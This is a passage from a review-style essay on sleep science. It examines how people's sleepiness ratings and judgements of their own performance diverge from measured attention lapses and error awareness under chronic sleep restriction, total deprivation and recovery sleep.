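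The pooled sleepiness figure combines two different reactions. People who slept from 03:00 to 07:00 had significantly more lapses than the controls but felt no sleepier and reported a better mood, even though they gave these ratings straight after ten minutes of slow responses. People who slept from 23:00 to 03:00 felt sleepier and more fatigued than the controls, but most of their PVT scores were not significantly worse.

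The late sleepers felt better than the early sleepers, but when Dang and colleagues compared the two groups directly, they found no significant difference on any PVT score. The experiment suggests that two groups can lose the same amount of sleep and perform about equally badly but feel very different, depending on when they had to get up. At 13:00 the early sleepers had been awake for ten hours and the late sleepers for six, but this doesn't seem to explain the result, because the pattern was similar when the researchers matched the groups on hours since waking.

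The early and late groups came from separate experiments, which weakens the comparison. Within each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to short or normal sleep, but not to early or late sleep. Dang and colleagues interpret the late sleepers' ratings as a sign that people recalibrate how they judge their impairment. Two nights seems a short time for that, and the volunteers rated their sleepiness and mood, not their impairment.

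Koa and Lo found a similar mismatch within a single day. Their one-block group slept only two hours that night, ending at their usual waking time. In the early afternoon, they rated themselves no sleepier than they had the evening before and not significantly sleepier than the rested group, yet they were slower on the PVT and had more lapses than that group. By late afternoon they felt sleepy again. The experiment tested acute sleep loss, not adaptation over many nights. It shows that sleepiness ratings can look normal for part of a day when performance is impaired, although a non-significant difference doesn't establish that the two groups were equally sleepy.

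### Sleepiness now and the chance of dozing off

Verhoef and colleagues' field study is useful here because it asked about sleepiness in two different ways. Volunteers rated themselves on the KSS and the SSS when prompted, up to ten times a day. Once a day they also completed the Epworth Sleepiness Scale, rating how likely they were to doze off in each of eight everyday situations. The study didn't test performance, so it can't show a divergence between ratings and performance, and three nights would be too few to see a plateau in any case.

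On the third day of short sleep, the average KSS rating was 5, "neither alert nor sleepy". Epworth scores averaged 11 across the three days, compared with 4.2 on normal sleep, and soon passed the clinical cut-off for excessive daytime sleepiness. So people who described themselves as neither alert nor sleepy when prompted also reported that they would be quite likely to fall asleep in ordinary situations. Verhoef and colleagues suggest that being busy may have made the sleepiness less noticeable at those moments. If so, these people knew they were sleepier than their KSS ratings indicated, and a moderate KSS rating is poor evidence that someone is unaware of being tired.

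### Forced desynchrony

Most of the results so far come from daytime tests. They also do not separate the effect of time awake from that of the body clock, because the two normally change together. Someone who has been awake for 20 hours is usually tested in the small hours, so it is hard to say how much of the impairment comes from the long wakefulness and how much from the time of day.

Forced desynchrony separates the effects of time awake from those of the body clock. Researchers keep people in dim light, without clocks or other cues to the time, on a "day" so much longer or shorter than 24 hours that the body clock can't follow it and keeps to its own cycle of about 24.2 hours. *Contrasting Effects of Sleep Restriction, Total Sleep Deprivation, and Sleep Timing* describes one schedule that allows 9 hours 20 minutes for sleep, followed by 18 hours 40 minutes awake. On this 28-hour day,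 bedtime moves four hours later each time and returns to its original hour after six cycles. Over the whole experiment, people wake up in the biological morning, afternoon, evening and night. Researchers can then compare tests taken after the same time awake at different points of the body clock, or at the same point after different times awake.

Experiments of this kind showed that the effects of time awake and the body clock don't simply add up. *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model* gives an example from a digit-symbol task. When the body clock is at 22:00 and strongly promotes wakefulness, people perform only slightly worse after 25 hours awake. When it is at 06:00, they perform fairly well after 5 to 10 hours awake but very badly after 20 to 25.

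To study chronic sleep restriction, researchers keep the long day but reduce the share of it that people spend in bed. Cohen, Wang and colleagues (2010) used an extreme schedule of this kind in *Uncovering Residual Effects of Chronic Sleep Loss on Human Performance*. Nine volunteers stayed awake for almost 33 hours and then had 10 hours in bed, repeating this cycle twelve times in three weeks. They averaged 5.6 hours in bed per 24 hours and slept for about 5 of them. The controls were eight men from an earlier experiment who had followed an equally long cycle but spent a third of it in bed, or 8 hours per 24.

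Median reaction times on the PVT, averaged over all positions of the body clock, were as follows:

| Group and time awake | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls, 2 h awake | 270 ms | 305 ms | 309 ms |
| Short sleep, 2 h awake | 256 ms | 278 ms | 291 ms |
| Short sleep, 30 h awake | 667 ms | 1,954 ms | 2,013 ms |

Chronic sleep loss had almost no effect on reaction times soon after waking, but it made them deteriorate much faster as people stayed awake. Two hours after waking, the sleep-restricted group was no slower than the controls, even in the third week. After 30 hours awake, its median reaction time was two seconds, so half the responses in a test took at least four times the threshold for a lapse. The controls slowed by only about 30% between 2 and 26 hours awake. In the restricted group, each additional hour awake added 24 milliseconds to reaction time in the first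 week and 69 in the second.

Most of this deterioration occurred late in the biological night, at the equivalent of about 03:00 to 07:00. In the biological afternoon and early evening, the restricted group performed well despite weeks of short sleep. Cohen and colleagues infer that people who are chronically short of sleep may get "a false sense of recovery" from doing well in the first hours of a normal day. They report no sleepiness ratings, so the paper doesn't show how the volunteers judged their own state, but the performance data show why the mistake would be easy to make. A sleep-restricted doctor who tested herself two hours after a long sleep would get a normal result that was accurate for that hour, but she would be wrong to expect the same result at the end of a night shift.

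### The greatest mismatch at night

Zhou, Ferguson and colleagues (2012), in *Mismatch between subjective alertness and objective performance under sleep restriction*, used forced desynchrony to compare ratings with performance directly. They put 27 young men on a 28-hour day. Thirteen had 9.33 hours in bed per cycle, equivalent to 8 hours in an ordinary day, and the other 14 had 4.67 hours, equivalent to 4. The men took the PVT and rated their alertness on a visual analogue scale, a line with opposite extremes at its ends.

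Reaction times and alertness ratings have different units, so the researchers converted each man's scores to distances from his baseline average, in units of his own baseline standard deviation. In the group with normal sleep, ratings and performance moved away from baseline by similar amounts. In the sleep-restricted group, performance moved further than ratings, and the difference was largest during the biological night.

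This is probably the best evidence in this group of experiments that the gap is real and depends on the time of day, but the method of scaling may have inflated it. Rested people's reaction times vary little from test to test, and a small baseline standard deviation makes any later slowing look large. Ratings also have a maximum, while a very tired person's reaction times can become many times longer than normal. For these reasons alone, one would expect performance to worsen more than the ratings at the worst time of night. The two measures matched in the rested group, whose men were also tested at night, which partly answers this objection. But those men became far less impaired, so their results can't show whether the measures would still match under extreme impairment.

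Zhou and colleagues conclude that sleep-restricted people are likely to underestimate their impairment. But like Van Dongen, they asked the men only how they felt, not how well they were performing.

The same team's results also suggest caution in generalising from Cohen's near-normal mornings. In *Sleep, wake and phase dependent changes in neurobehavioral function under forced desynchrony*, Zhou, Ferguson and colleagues (2011) found that sleep restriction clearly harmed performance during the biological night even when people had not been awake for long. The length of the preceding sleep probably explains the difference. Cohen's volunteers had 10 hours in bed before each long spell awake, enough to clear most of the immediate pressure to sleep, whereas Zhou's team suspected that this pressure remained high in their own volunteers after shorter sleep. Performing well in the first few hours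 awake may therefore depend on having just had a long sleep.

### Feeling restored and being restored

People who sleep too little during the week often try to catch up at the weekend, and they stop when they feel better. This is sensible only if their performance has also recovered by then.

Siobhan Banks and colleagues published the largest experiment on the question in 2010, with 159 adults. According to the review *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction*, the volunteers had five nights with 4 hours in bed and then one recovery night with 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 hours, while a control group had 10 hours every night. The more sleep people got on the recovery night, the better they became at staying awake and at processing information quickly. Vigilant attention, sleepiness and mood followed a different pattern. Even after 10 hours in bed, the volunteers had more PVT lapses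 and rated themselves sleepier than when rested, so their feelings were a fairly accurate sign that they hadn't fully recovered.

Belenky's 3-hour group had shown the opposite pattern in 2003. They felt normal after one 8-hour night, but their speed was still below baseline on the third day. The later experiment by Banks and colleagues produced a result much closer to Belenky's than to their own 2010 result. After five nights with 4 hours in bed, people who then had 8, 10 or 12 hours in bed rated their sleepiness on the KSS at levels no longer significantly different from baseline. Their PVT performance also improved, but even 12 hours in bed did not return it to baseline.

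These two experiments used the same restriction and the same scale but got different results for how people feel after 10 hours in bed. Sample size is a plausible reason. The 2010 experiment spread 159 people over seven conditions, an average of about 23 in each. The later experiment had 10 or 11 people in each long-sleep group, so a small amount of leftover sleepiness could go undetected. If so, the two results are compatible. A long night would remove most of the extra sleepiness, but perhaps not all of it, and leave a deficit in attention that is easier to detect. Sleepiness ratings would then have recovered further than performance.

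Rabat's volunteers are a more ambiguous case. On the third day of recovery, after three nights with 8 hours in bed, their mean KSS rating was 2.9, slightly below the 3.2 they had started with. They no longer had significantly more lapses on the reaction test than at baseline, but they still made significantly more errors on a Go/No-Go task, in which an arrow appears on a screen and the person must respond if it points right and hold back if it points left. The errors were responses to left-pointing arrows, so on the face of it the men felt fine but still had poorer self-control.

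But on the second and third recovery days they also responded to the right-pointing arrows faster than at baseline, and people who respond faster generally make more errors of this kind. They may have been in a hurry after nearly two weeks in a laboratory, but the study had no rested control group to check this against. The second day of recovery would have been more informative about attention, because lapses were still elevated then, but Rabat and colleagues did not collect KSS ratings that day.

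In every one of these recovery experiments where sleepiness ratings and performance recovered at different times, the ratings returned to normal first. People who stop catching up on sleep when they feel rested would therefore tend to stop too early.

Even a full return to baseline for a day would not mean that the effects of the short nights had gone. In the later Banks experiment, everyone went back to 4 hours in bed after a single night that ranged, depending on the group, from no sleep to 12 hours in bed. Within days the groups had largely converged, and lapses continued along roughly the same path as before that night. Its length slightly affected lapses during this second period but had no detectable effect on sleepiness ratings. Banks and colleagues attribute this to a lasting influence of earlier sleep, and suggest that catching up for a night or two leaves a hidden vulnerability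 to the next run of short nights. Someone who felt much better after a long Saturday night could judge her state on Sunday correctly and still badly misjudge how she would cope with the coming week.

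## Experiments that ask people to judge their own performance

Some experiments ask people to rate their performance rather than their sleepiness. People take a test and estimate how well they did, or how sure they are of each answer, and the researchers compare these estimates with the actual results. Most of these experiments kept people awake for at least one whole night, so they are only indirect evidence about repeated short nights.

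### Sums, night shifts and 60 hours awake

Baranski, Pigeau and Angus published an early experiment of this kind in 1994, which Boardman, Porcheret and colleagues describe in their 2021 review, *The impact of sleep loss on performance monitoring and error-monitoring*. Sixteen men stayed awake for 46 hours, added numbers in their heads and stated their confidence after each answer. The researchers then drew a calibration curve, which shows the proportion of correct answers at each level of confidence.

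People are well calibrated if they are right about 90% of the time when they are 90% sure of an answer, and about 60% of the time when they are 60% sure. The men in the 1994 experiment were well calibrated, and losing sleep did not change that.

Baranski's later experiments suggest that the accuracy of self-assessment during sleep loss depends on the task. In 2007 he tested 64 people during 28 hours awake. They were well calibrated on addition and overconfident about general knowledge, and sleep loss changed neither pattern. In a 1997 experiment on stimulants, people who stayed awake for 64 hours judged their performance on a perceptual comparison task accurately for the first 54 hours, then overestimated it.

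In *The ability to self-monitor performance during a week of simulated night shifts*, Dorrian, Lamond and colleagues (2003) followed 15 people aged 19 to 25 through seven consecutive shifts from 23:00 to 07:00. Every hour the volunteers took the PVT, a tracking task and a grammatical reasoning test scored for accuracy and speed. Before and after each test they rated their alertness and performance on visual analogue scales. The researchers calculated how closely the ratings correlated with the results.

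Ratings made before a test correlated with performance at between 0.29 and 0.58, except for reasoning accuracy, where there was no significant correlation. Ratings made afterwards correlated more strongly, at 0.52 to 0.75. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for. The earlier ratings, the only kind available to someone deciding whether to start a task, therefore accounted for 8% to 34% of the variation in performance, and the later ratings for 27% to 56%.

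On the first shift, volunteers' forecasts of their PVT performance correlated with the results at 0.82, but correlations were generally lower later in the week. The volunteers may have gradually lost track of their own performance. But tracking and reasoning speed were significantly impaired only on the first two shifts, and PVT performance on all but the last. If performance varied less later in the week, the correlations would have shrunk even if the volunteers' self-knowledge had stayed the same.

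The volunteers also lost less sleep than a week of night work suggests. *The impact of a week of simulated night work* (Lamond, Dorrian and colleagues, 2003) describes what appears to be the same week, in which the volunteers went out into natural light after each shift. They slept about as long during the day as they had on their baseline night. Their main difficulty was working when the body clock promotes sleep, so the lower correlations later in the week are weak evidence about chronic sleep restriction.

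Boardman, Bei and colleagues (2018), in *The ability to self-monitor cognitive performance during 60 h total sleep deprivation*, measured whether people were too optimistic or pessimistic about their performance, which a correlation can't show. They kept 40 adults awake for 66 hours, with the last tests at 60 hours, and tested them again after two 8-hour recovery nights. The volunteers took the PVT and an arithmetic test in which they repeatedly subtracted 1, 3 or 7. They reported how fast or accurate they had been, and the researchers compared these reports with the actual results.

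While awake, the volunteers judged their PVT performance accurately. They underestimated their performance on arithmetic, and did so more as the subtraction got harder. This is a failure of self-assessment, but it would lead people to stop work too early rather than too late.

The accurate PVT judgements should be interpreted with some caution. Dorrian's team suspected that the reaction times shown on the screen made PVT ratings more accurate. The 2018 experiment also scored the PVT by median reaction time, which a few very long delays barely change. A volunteer could therefore judge her typical speed correctly and still have little idea how often she had lapsed.

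After the two recovery nights the error reversed, and people overestimated how much their PVT performance had improved. Similarly, in the recovery experiments of Belenky and Banks, sleepiness ratings returned to normal before performance did.

People may judge their performance partly by how sleepy they feel. During the week of night shifts, alertness ratings correlated with performance ratings at between 0.39 and 0.69, and Dorrian and colleagues concluded that the performance ratings probably depended to some extent on alertness ratings. In the 2018 experiment, sleepiness predicted performance ratings at several sessions, but only for the PVT. Sleepiness would be a poor guide after many short nights, when it has stopped rising but performance is still getting worse.

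### Above or below the median

Sundelin and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 182 healthy people aged 18 to 45. All of them were told to spend 8 to 9 hours in bed at home for three nights. The researchers then randomly assigned half of them to another normal night and half to a supervised night without sleep. The next day, at about 08:00, 12:30 and 16:30, everyone took five short tests on a smartphone:

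- a two-minute reaction test, in which they touched the screen whenever the letter "p" appeared
- two minutes of adding pairs of two-digit numbers
- a working memory test of the order in which seven squares in a grid had flashed
- a word memory test, in which they picked out 12 studied words from a list that also contained 12 new ones
- the Stroop test, in which they named the colour of the letters in a colour word and ignored what the word said

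After each test, participants rated their performance from 1 to 9. Because such ratings are ambiguous, the researchers checked only whether people who performed at or above the median also gave themselves a rating at or above the median, and whether the rest gave themselves one below it.

Sleep-deprived people placed themselves correctly 55% of the time and rested people 59%. Random ratings would be correct about half the time, or slightly more often on tests where many people tie at the median, so neither group did much better than chance.

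The researchers used a Bayesian analysis, which assigns a probability to each possible size of the difference between the groups. They treated 10 percentage points as the smallest difference that would matter in practice, a threshold they describe as somewhat arbitrary. The probability that the true difference was at least 10 points was well below 1%, and the probability that it was at least 5 points was 21%.

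This sounds more reassuring than it is. Because the rested group was right only 59% of the time, the sleep-deprived group would have had to do slightly worse than guessing to fall 10 points behind. Sundelin and colleagues acknowledge that such a floor effect may have hidden a real loss of accuracy. Their separate results for the five tests make this a serious possibility:

| Test | Rested people placed correctly | Sleep-deprived people placed correctly | Probability that the difference exceeds 10 points |
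|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction test | 44–55% | 41–52% | 5.6% |
| Addition | 51–62% | 52–63% | 3.5% |
| Working memory | 62–73% | 54–64% | 39% |
| Word memory | 63–73% | 57–67% | 16% |
| Stroop test | 46–57% | 45–56% | 3.4% |

Each range has a 90% probability of containing the true rate. On the reaction and Stroop tests, even rested people judged their own performance no better than chance, so these tests could not show a loss of accuracy. On the two memory tests, rested people clearly had some idea of how they had done, and sleep-deprived people probably had less. The working memory result is the strongest sign of a loss, but the comparison was exploratory, and the difference is still more likely to be less than 10 points than more.

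To place themselves correctly, people also need some idea of how strangers perform on an unfamiliar test, which they may not have. Someone might know that she was slower than the day before and still be counted as wrong, because she was naturally quicker than most. That may be why people seemed to judge their reaction speed well in the 2018 experiment but no better than chance in this one.

As a group, the sleep-deprived people rated themselves lower. 51% of their ratings were at or above the overall median, compared with 68% in the rested group. Their performance had also fallen, so their ratings changed in the right direction. But their ratings fell by a similar amount on the Stroop test, where an earlier analysis of the same data had found no impairment. They may have lowered their ratings because they expected to do badly or because the test felt harder, rather than because they noticed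 mistakes.

The result can't be applied directly to chronic sleep restriction. These volunteers knew they had just missed a whole night of sleep, and their median sleepiness ratings were 7 or 8 out of 9, compared with 3 to 5 in the rested group, so they had an obvious reason to rate their performance lower. After ten short nights, people have to compare themselves with a fully rested day more than a week earlier, and they no longer feel much sleepier from one day to the next. Sundelin's team also compared different people over a single day, so the experiment can't show whether one person's judgement of her performance becomes less accurate over a week or two.

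There is less evidence on judgements after short nights, and it is mixed. In *Mild to moderate partial sleep deprivation is associated with increased impulsivity* (2020), young adults who had slept less than usual reported trying harder on an attention test and doing worse. They did perform worse, and the paper concludes that they were aware of it. However, people who merely believed that short sleep impairs performance could easily have given the same answers.

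Less reassuringly, Mathew and colleagues found that 15 men became more confident in their wrong answers on a visual memory test after five nights of sleep restricted to 5 hours. The 2021 review lists no other test of confidence under chronic restriction. The result comes from a conference abstract and a small group, but it concerns confidence in the mistakes themselves, which an overall rating of performance can miss.

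### Noticing an error as it happens

Experiments on error awareness, or noticing a mistake as one makes it, require participants to signal their own errors, so that researchers can separate the errors participants noticed from those they missed (Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier, 2013, *Assessing error awareness without relying on introspective judgment?*).

Boardman, Cross and colleagues (2024), in *Awareness of errors is reduced by sleep loss*, used the Error Awareness Task. Colour words appear one after another, and the person presses a button for each word unless it repeats the previous one or doesn't match the colour of its letters, as when "red" is written in green. In a five-minute version from *Sleep Deprivation in Young and Healthy Subjects Is More Sensitively Identified*, a study of skin conductance, each word appears for 0.9 seconds, with a 0.6-second gap before the next. At this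 pace people fall into a rhythm and sometimes press when they should hold back.

A participant who realises she has pressed wrongly then signals the error. If she makes 30 errors and signals 24, she noticed 80% of them. This percentage is separate from the number of errors, since a tired person could make twice as many and still notice 80%.

While people do the task, electrodes on the scalp record two changes in voltage that follow an error. The error-related negativity (ERN) is a brief negative wave within about a tenth of a second of the wrong press. Researchers long treated it as an automatic reaction that occurs whether or not the person notices the error. The error positivity (Pe) is a slower positive wave, roughly 200 to 400 milliseconds after the press. According to *Error-related negativity and error awareness in a Go/No-go task*, studies have consistently found that the Pe is larger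 for errors people report than for errors they miss.

*Error awareness and the insula* reports that in some later experiments, a smaller ERN also went with a lower chance of noticing the error. The Pe is still the more direct sign of awareness.

In the 2024 paper, 14 healthy people did the task after total sleep deprivation and 27 did it after sleep restriction. Sundelin's team, discussing the paper, describes the conditions as one night without sleep and three nights of restricted sleep. After restriction, people noticed a smaller share of their errors and took longer to notice them, and their Pe was smaller. Total deprivation had no detectable effect on error awareness, the ERN or the Pe. The paper's title is broader than its result, because only sleep restriction detectably reduced awareness.

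These results don't clearly show that three short nights damage error awareness more than one sleepless night does, because the groups differed in size. If each person served as their own control, a group of 14 would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least about 0.8 standard deviations of the individual changes. With 27 people, the minimum is about 0.55. The same moderate effect could easily have been significant in the restriction group and missed in the other.

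The paper's claim developed through two earlier conference abstracts. In *Differential effects of sleep deprivation and sleep restriction on error awareness*, Boardman, Bravo and colleagues (2021) mention thirteen healthy adults and present the work as the first study to compare the two conditions. Boardman, Cross and colleagues (2022) include the contrast with total deprivation in the full title of their abstract, which begins *Awareness of errors is impaired by sleep restriction*. The final paper keeps the contrast but describes the work as two studies, one of 14 people and one of 27, which makes it clearer that this was not a single balanced comparison. Boardman (2022) reports the same contrast in her thesis. Because all four accounts describe one project, their agreement is not replication.

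Other studies give the restriction result some support. In an experiment included in the 2021 review, Gossard and colleagues restricted 18 people to 4 hours of sleep a night for nine nights and found a smaller ERN and a smaller, later Pe. In a dissertation by Lust, also included in the review, people restricted to 4 hours were more likely than rested people to judge an incorrect response correct. Outside the laboratory, *The relationship between naturalistic sleep variation* tracked 60 students for a week and found weaker error monitoring in those who averaged less than 7 hours a night. Short sleepers may differ from other students in many ways, so this last finding can't show that short sleep caused the weaker monitoring.

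The evidence that one sleepless night is harmless is weaker. In a 2009 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, 16 people corrected fewer of their errors, and corrected them more slowly, after missing a night's sleep than when rested. They may have noticed fewer errors, since people normally have to notice an error before they can correct it, but they may also have noticed errors and been too slow to correct them.

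The Error Awareness Task also leaves out an important kind of failure, which is not responding at all. Its errors are button presses that people should have withheld, so there is always an action to notice. During a long PVT lapse people do nothing, so someone could notice most of her wrong presses and still not know how often she had lapsed.

### What the 2021 review found

The 2021 review by Boardman and colleagues covers 28 studies, of which 16 examined performance judgements, nine examined error monitoring and three examined both. Twenty used total sleep deprivation and only eight used restriction. The reviewers left out experiments like Van Dongen's, which compared performance only with sleepiness ratings.

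Seven studies found that sleep loss changed how accurately people judged their own performance, on 14 tasks in all. People underestimated themselves more on six tasks, overestimated themselves more on five and became more accurate on three. The reviewers summarise this as more cautious judgement on nine of the 14 tasks, but that count includes the three on which people became more accurate.

The reviewers could include only seven studies in their meta-analysis of performance judgements, and the result differed from their overall summary. People underestimated themselves whether rested or not, but tended to do so less after losing sleep. This difference was clear only for tests of attention. None of the studies in which sleep-deprived people overestimated themselves had published enough data to be included, so the pooled result probably makes tired people look more pessimistic than they are.

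A smaller gap also does not necessarily mean better self-knowledge. Suppose a woman always guesses that she got 70% right. If she scores 85% when rested and 75% when tired, her underestimate shrinks from 15 points to 5. She seems to judge herself better when tired, although she has not noticed that her performance dropped.

Results on error monitoring were more consistent. Six of ten studies found a smaller error-related negativity after sleep loss, and five of nine found a smaller error positivity, though one study found a larger error positivity in one analysis. When the reviewers pooled seven studies, both responses were reliably smaller. Most of this evidence came from total sleep deprivation, which is another reason to doubt that the null result in 14 people means a sleepless night is harmless.

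But none of the studies in the review asked people to signal their errors, so the reduced Pe was only indirect evidence that they noticed fewer. Researchers average the Pe over many errors, so it can also shrink if tired people notice their errors at less consistent times. The waves then no longer line up, and their average is lower and flatter even if each wave is as large as before. The 2024 experiment addressed part of this problem by recording people's own reports alongside their brain responses.

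Brain responses can also change more than behaviour does. Chmiel and Nadobnik (2026), in *Neurophysiology of Sleep-Deprivation Part 1*, reviewed 82 studies, mainly of total deprivation, and repeatedly found abnormal brain responses where performance had declined only modestly. A smaller brain response alone therefore does not prove that someone has lost insight.

Boardman and colleagues are especially critical of studies that treat a correlation between judgement and performance as a measure of awareness. If three people score 60%, 70% and 80% but estimate 80%, 90% and 100%, the correlation is perfect, although each is overconfident by 20 points. Researchers also often found a significant correlation in rested people but not in tired people, and concluded that the relationship had changed without testing whether the two correlations differed. In four sleep-restriction experiments, mostly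 on driving, people's ratings of their performance fell after short sleep even where the correlations were not significant.

Response bias, such as a tired person's tendency to lower every rating, is harder to deal with. Task difficulty matters too, because people can more easily tell their right answers from their wrong ones when the task is easy. No study in the review controlled for either.

The reviewers recommend asking for confidence after every answer and calculating a measure called meta-d′. In signal detection theory, d′ expresses how well someone distinguishes two kinds of item, such as old and new words. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce a person's confidence ratings if she made perfect use of her evidence when giving them. If her d′ is 2 and her meta-d′ is 1, her confidence reflects only half of the sensitivity shown in her answers. In principle, lowering all her ratings would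 not by itself change that result.

When researchers can ask only one question per test, the reviewers advise having people estimate their performance in the same units as the score, such as percentage correct, rather than rate it from poor to excellent. Sundelin's experiment, the largest in the field, used a nine-point rating scale of this second kind, so it could show whether people knew which half of the group they belonged to, but not how far their self-assessments were from their actual scores.

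## How well a sleepiness rating predicts one person's performance

Most of the results so far are group averages, which show that ratings and lapses diverge over a run of short nights. But a supervisor deciding whether someone can start a shift has one rating from one person at one time. She can compare it with the same person's ratings at other times (a within-person comparison) or with other people's ratings (a between-person comparison). The rating's usefulness depends on which comparison she makes, because a scale can work well for one and fail for the other.

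Suppose four people rate their sleepiness on the KSS and take the PVT three times in one day, with these invented results:

| Person | Morning | Afternoon | Night | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | KSS 2, 1 lapse | KSS 3, 4 lapses | KSS 4, 7 lapses | KSS 3, 4 lapses |
| Ben | KSS 2, 9 lapses | KSS 3, 12 lapses | KSS 4, 15 lapses | KSS 3, 12 lapses |
| Cara | KSS 6, 1 lapse | KSS 7, 4 lapses | KSS 8, 7 lapses | KSS 7, 4 lapses |
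| Dan | KSS 6, 9 lapses | KSS 7, 12 lapses | KSS 8, 15 lapses | KSS 7, 12 lapses |

For each person, every extra point on the KSS goes with three more lapses, so the within-person correlation is 1. The between-person correlation is zero, because the two people who feel sleepier on average lapse no more than the other two. Pooling all 12 pairs of ratings and lapse counts gives a correlation of about 0.2, which describes neither relationship.

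If a supervisor sent home whoever gave the highest sleepiness rating, she would be as likely to send Cara home as Dan, and she would keep Ben, who lapses 15 times at night but reports only a 4. With a record of Ben's earlier ratings and lapses, she could interpret his 4 correctly, but only while the relationship between the two stays the same. If he still reports a 4 after two weeks of short nights but now lapses 25 times, she would underestimate his lapses even with that record.

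Real people seem to resemble the invented ones to some extent. *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance Using Self-Reported Alertness, Circadian Phase* (Bermudez, Klerman and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2003 experiment in which Leproult's team kept eight people awake. Each person's alertness ratings and test scores rose and fell at similar times, but how far someone's ratings fell was unrelated to how far their performance fell. The attention task lasted only four minutes, which may have been too short to show the full impairment.

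### Whether the sleepiest people lapse most

In 2004, Van Dongen's laboratory studied differences between people by keeping the same 21 adults awake for 36 hours on three occasions, at least two weeks apart. The volunteers had 12 hours in bed each night for a week before two of the sessions and 6 hours before the other. Every two hours during each session, they took several tests, including a 20-minute PVT, and rated their sleepiness, fatigue, mood, effort and performance.

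The researchers first checked whether each person reacted to sleep loss in the same way each time, using the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in a measure that comes from lasting differences between people. Across the two sessions that followed long nights, it was 0.90 for the KSS, 0.79 for the performance ratings and 0.68 for lapses, so people felt and performed in a fairly stable way when sleepless. The differences between people were also larger than the effect of the previous week's sleep. A week of 6-hour nights raised KSS ratings in the sleepless session by about half a step, while the standard deviation between people was nearly two steps.

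But the people who felt worst did not reliably perform worst. The researchers ran a factor analysis, which groups measures that rank people in a similar order. All the self-ratings, including those of performance and sleepiness, fell into one group, the tests of memory and mental speed into another, and PVT lapses into a third. This fits the suspicion from Dorrian's night-shift experiment that people judge their performance partly by how tired they feel.

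The analysis probably makes feeling and performance look more separate than they are. The researchers chose a method that keeps the groups uncorrelated, and they had only about 20 people for 13 measures. They also didn't subtract each person's rested level, so someone who always picks high numbers counted as very sleepy. They left out the ratings of one volunteer who gave the same rating every time. Leproult's team looked at how much each person declined and still found no relationship, but they had only eight people.

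In *Healthy Adults Display Long-Term Trait-Like Neurobehavioral Resilience and Vulnerability to Sleep Loss*, Dennis, Wohl and colleagues (2017) restricted 24 adults to 4 hours in bed for five nights, then repeated the procedure an average of two and a half years later. After the fifth night, people's average KSS ratings ranged from 1.4 to 8.8, almost the whole scale. Their combined lapses and false starts ranged from 0.6 to 24.8 per test.

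Both measures were stable across the years, with intraclass correlations of 0.79 for the KSS and 0.83 for lapses, but the correlation between the two was only 0.27 and not significant. It was 0.29 in 23 adults who twice stayed awake for 36 hours. Measurement noise can't explain much of this weakness, because correcting for it raises the 0.27 only to about 0.33. Chance could explain more, because with 24 people a result of 0.27 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.6. People who rate themselves sleepier may well lapse somewhat more often.

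How well a rating predicts performance may also depend on what people are asked. In the sleepless group, those who reported less vigour on a mood questionnaire had slower reactions, with a correlation of 0.61. This was the only significant result among 12 comparisons of ratings with test scores in that group, but it remains significant after correction for the number of comparisons. After short nights, the same correlation was 0.38 and not significant, in a smaller sample of 19.

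### Equal sleepiness at different ages

People of different ages can give the same sleepiness rating but perform differently. Zitting, Münch and colleagues (2018), in *Young adults are more vulnerable to chronic sleep deficiency*, put 12 young and 12 older adults on a 28-hour day for three weeks, with 6.5 hours in bed per cycle, equivalent to 5.6 hours in a 24-hour day. Everyone had first spent three days with 16 hours in bed a day to clear any existing sleep debt, and the two groups had similar KSS ratings and lapses at baseline.

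Over the three weeks, the groups rated themselves about equally sleepy, but the young adults had significantly more lapses every week. They did worse even three hours after waking. Electrode recordings suggested that the young adults were closer to sleep, not just less careful. During the PVT they had about twice as many slow eye movements, a sign of drowsiness, and were more likely to fall asleep briefly.

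The effect of age on the ratings varied with time awake and circadian phase, so the groups may not have felt exactly the same. Follow-up tests, however, showed no difference between them at any particular time. Still, an employer who applied one KSS cut-off to everybody would probably accept more lapses from younger workers than from older ones.

When both groups in the experiment are combined, lapses increased each week, while sleepiness ratings peaked in the second week. In the third week, people lapsed more than before without rating themselves sleepier.

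### Predicting a test score from a rating

In Cohen's three-week experiment, volunteers stayed awake for almost 33 hours at a time, but the study did not show how they judged their own state. To find out, Bermudez and colleagues analysed alertness ratings from the same nine volunteers and eight controls. Every half hour, participants had marked a point on a line between "sleepy" and "alert", which the researchers scored from 0 to 100. They paired each test with the nearest rating if the two were no more than 45 minutes apart.

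The ratings were far from useless. When people rated themselves at 42.6 or lower, 92% of their PVT sessions contained at least one lapse, compared with 56% when they rated themselves at 83.4 or higher. But more than half of the sessions in which people felt very alert still contained a lapse. One lapse in ten minutes is a strict criterion, since rested people have them too, so average reaction times give a better idea of the danger:

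| Alertness rating | Mean reaction time, controls | Mean reaction time, short sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Highest fifth | 304 ms | 447 ms |
| Lowest fifth | 574 ms | 2,592 ms |

Within each group, people who rated themselves less alert responded more slowly. But among people who gave low ratings, average reaction times were more than four times as long in those chronically short of sleep as in controls. Very long delays inflate these averages, and the 447-millisecond average combines sessions that ranged from normal to very slow.

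The restricted volunteers noticed that something was wrong. Their average alertness rating fell from 81 in the first week to 53 in the third, while their mean reaction time rose from 369 to 1,511 milliseconds. The controls' reaction time rose from 322 to 593 milliseconds, but their rating barely changed, from 65 to 63. The controls, who had enough time in bed, arguably showed the larger mismatch between feeling and performance over time. Comparing the groups' ratings in the first week would also have been misleading, because the restricted volunteers rated themselves more alert than the controls but were slower.

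Bermudez and colleagues then tested how well they could predict performance from four things: the alertness rating (A), circadian phase (C), hours since waking (T) and accumulated sleep loss (W). They calculated sleep loss from scheduled hours in bed, because employers are more likely to know these than actual sleep. The model that fitted best has two steps:

X = A + b₆ cos(C + b₇) + b₈T

log(mean reaction time) = b₁ + (b₂W + b₃) × e^(b₄ + b₅X) / (1 + e^(b₄ + b₅X))

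The model first adjusts the person's rating for the body clock and the time awake. An S-shaped curve then converts the adjusted rating, X, into a reaction time. Accumulated sleep loss changes the height of the curve, so the same adjusted rating can correspond to slower reactions after three weeks of short sleep than at the start. The researchers estimated the b values from the data, allowing for differences between individuals.

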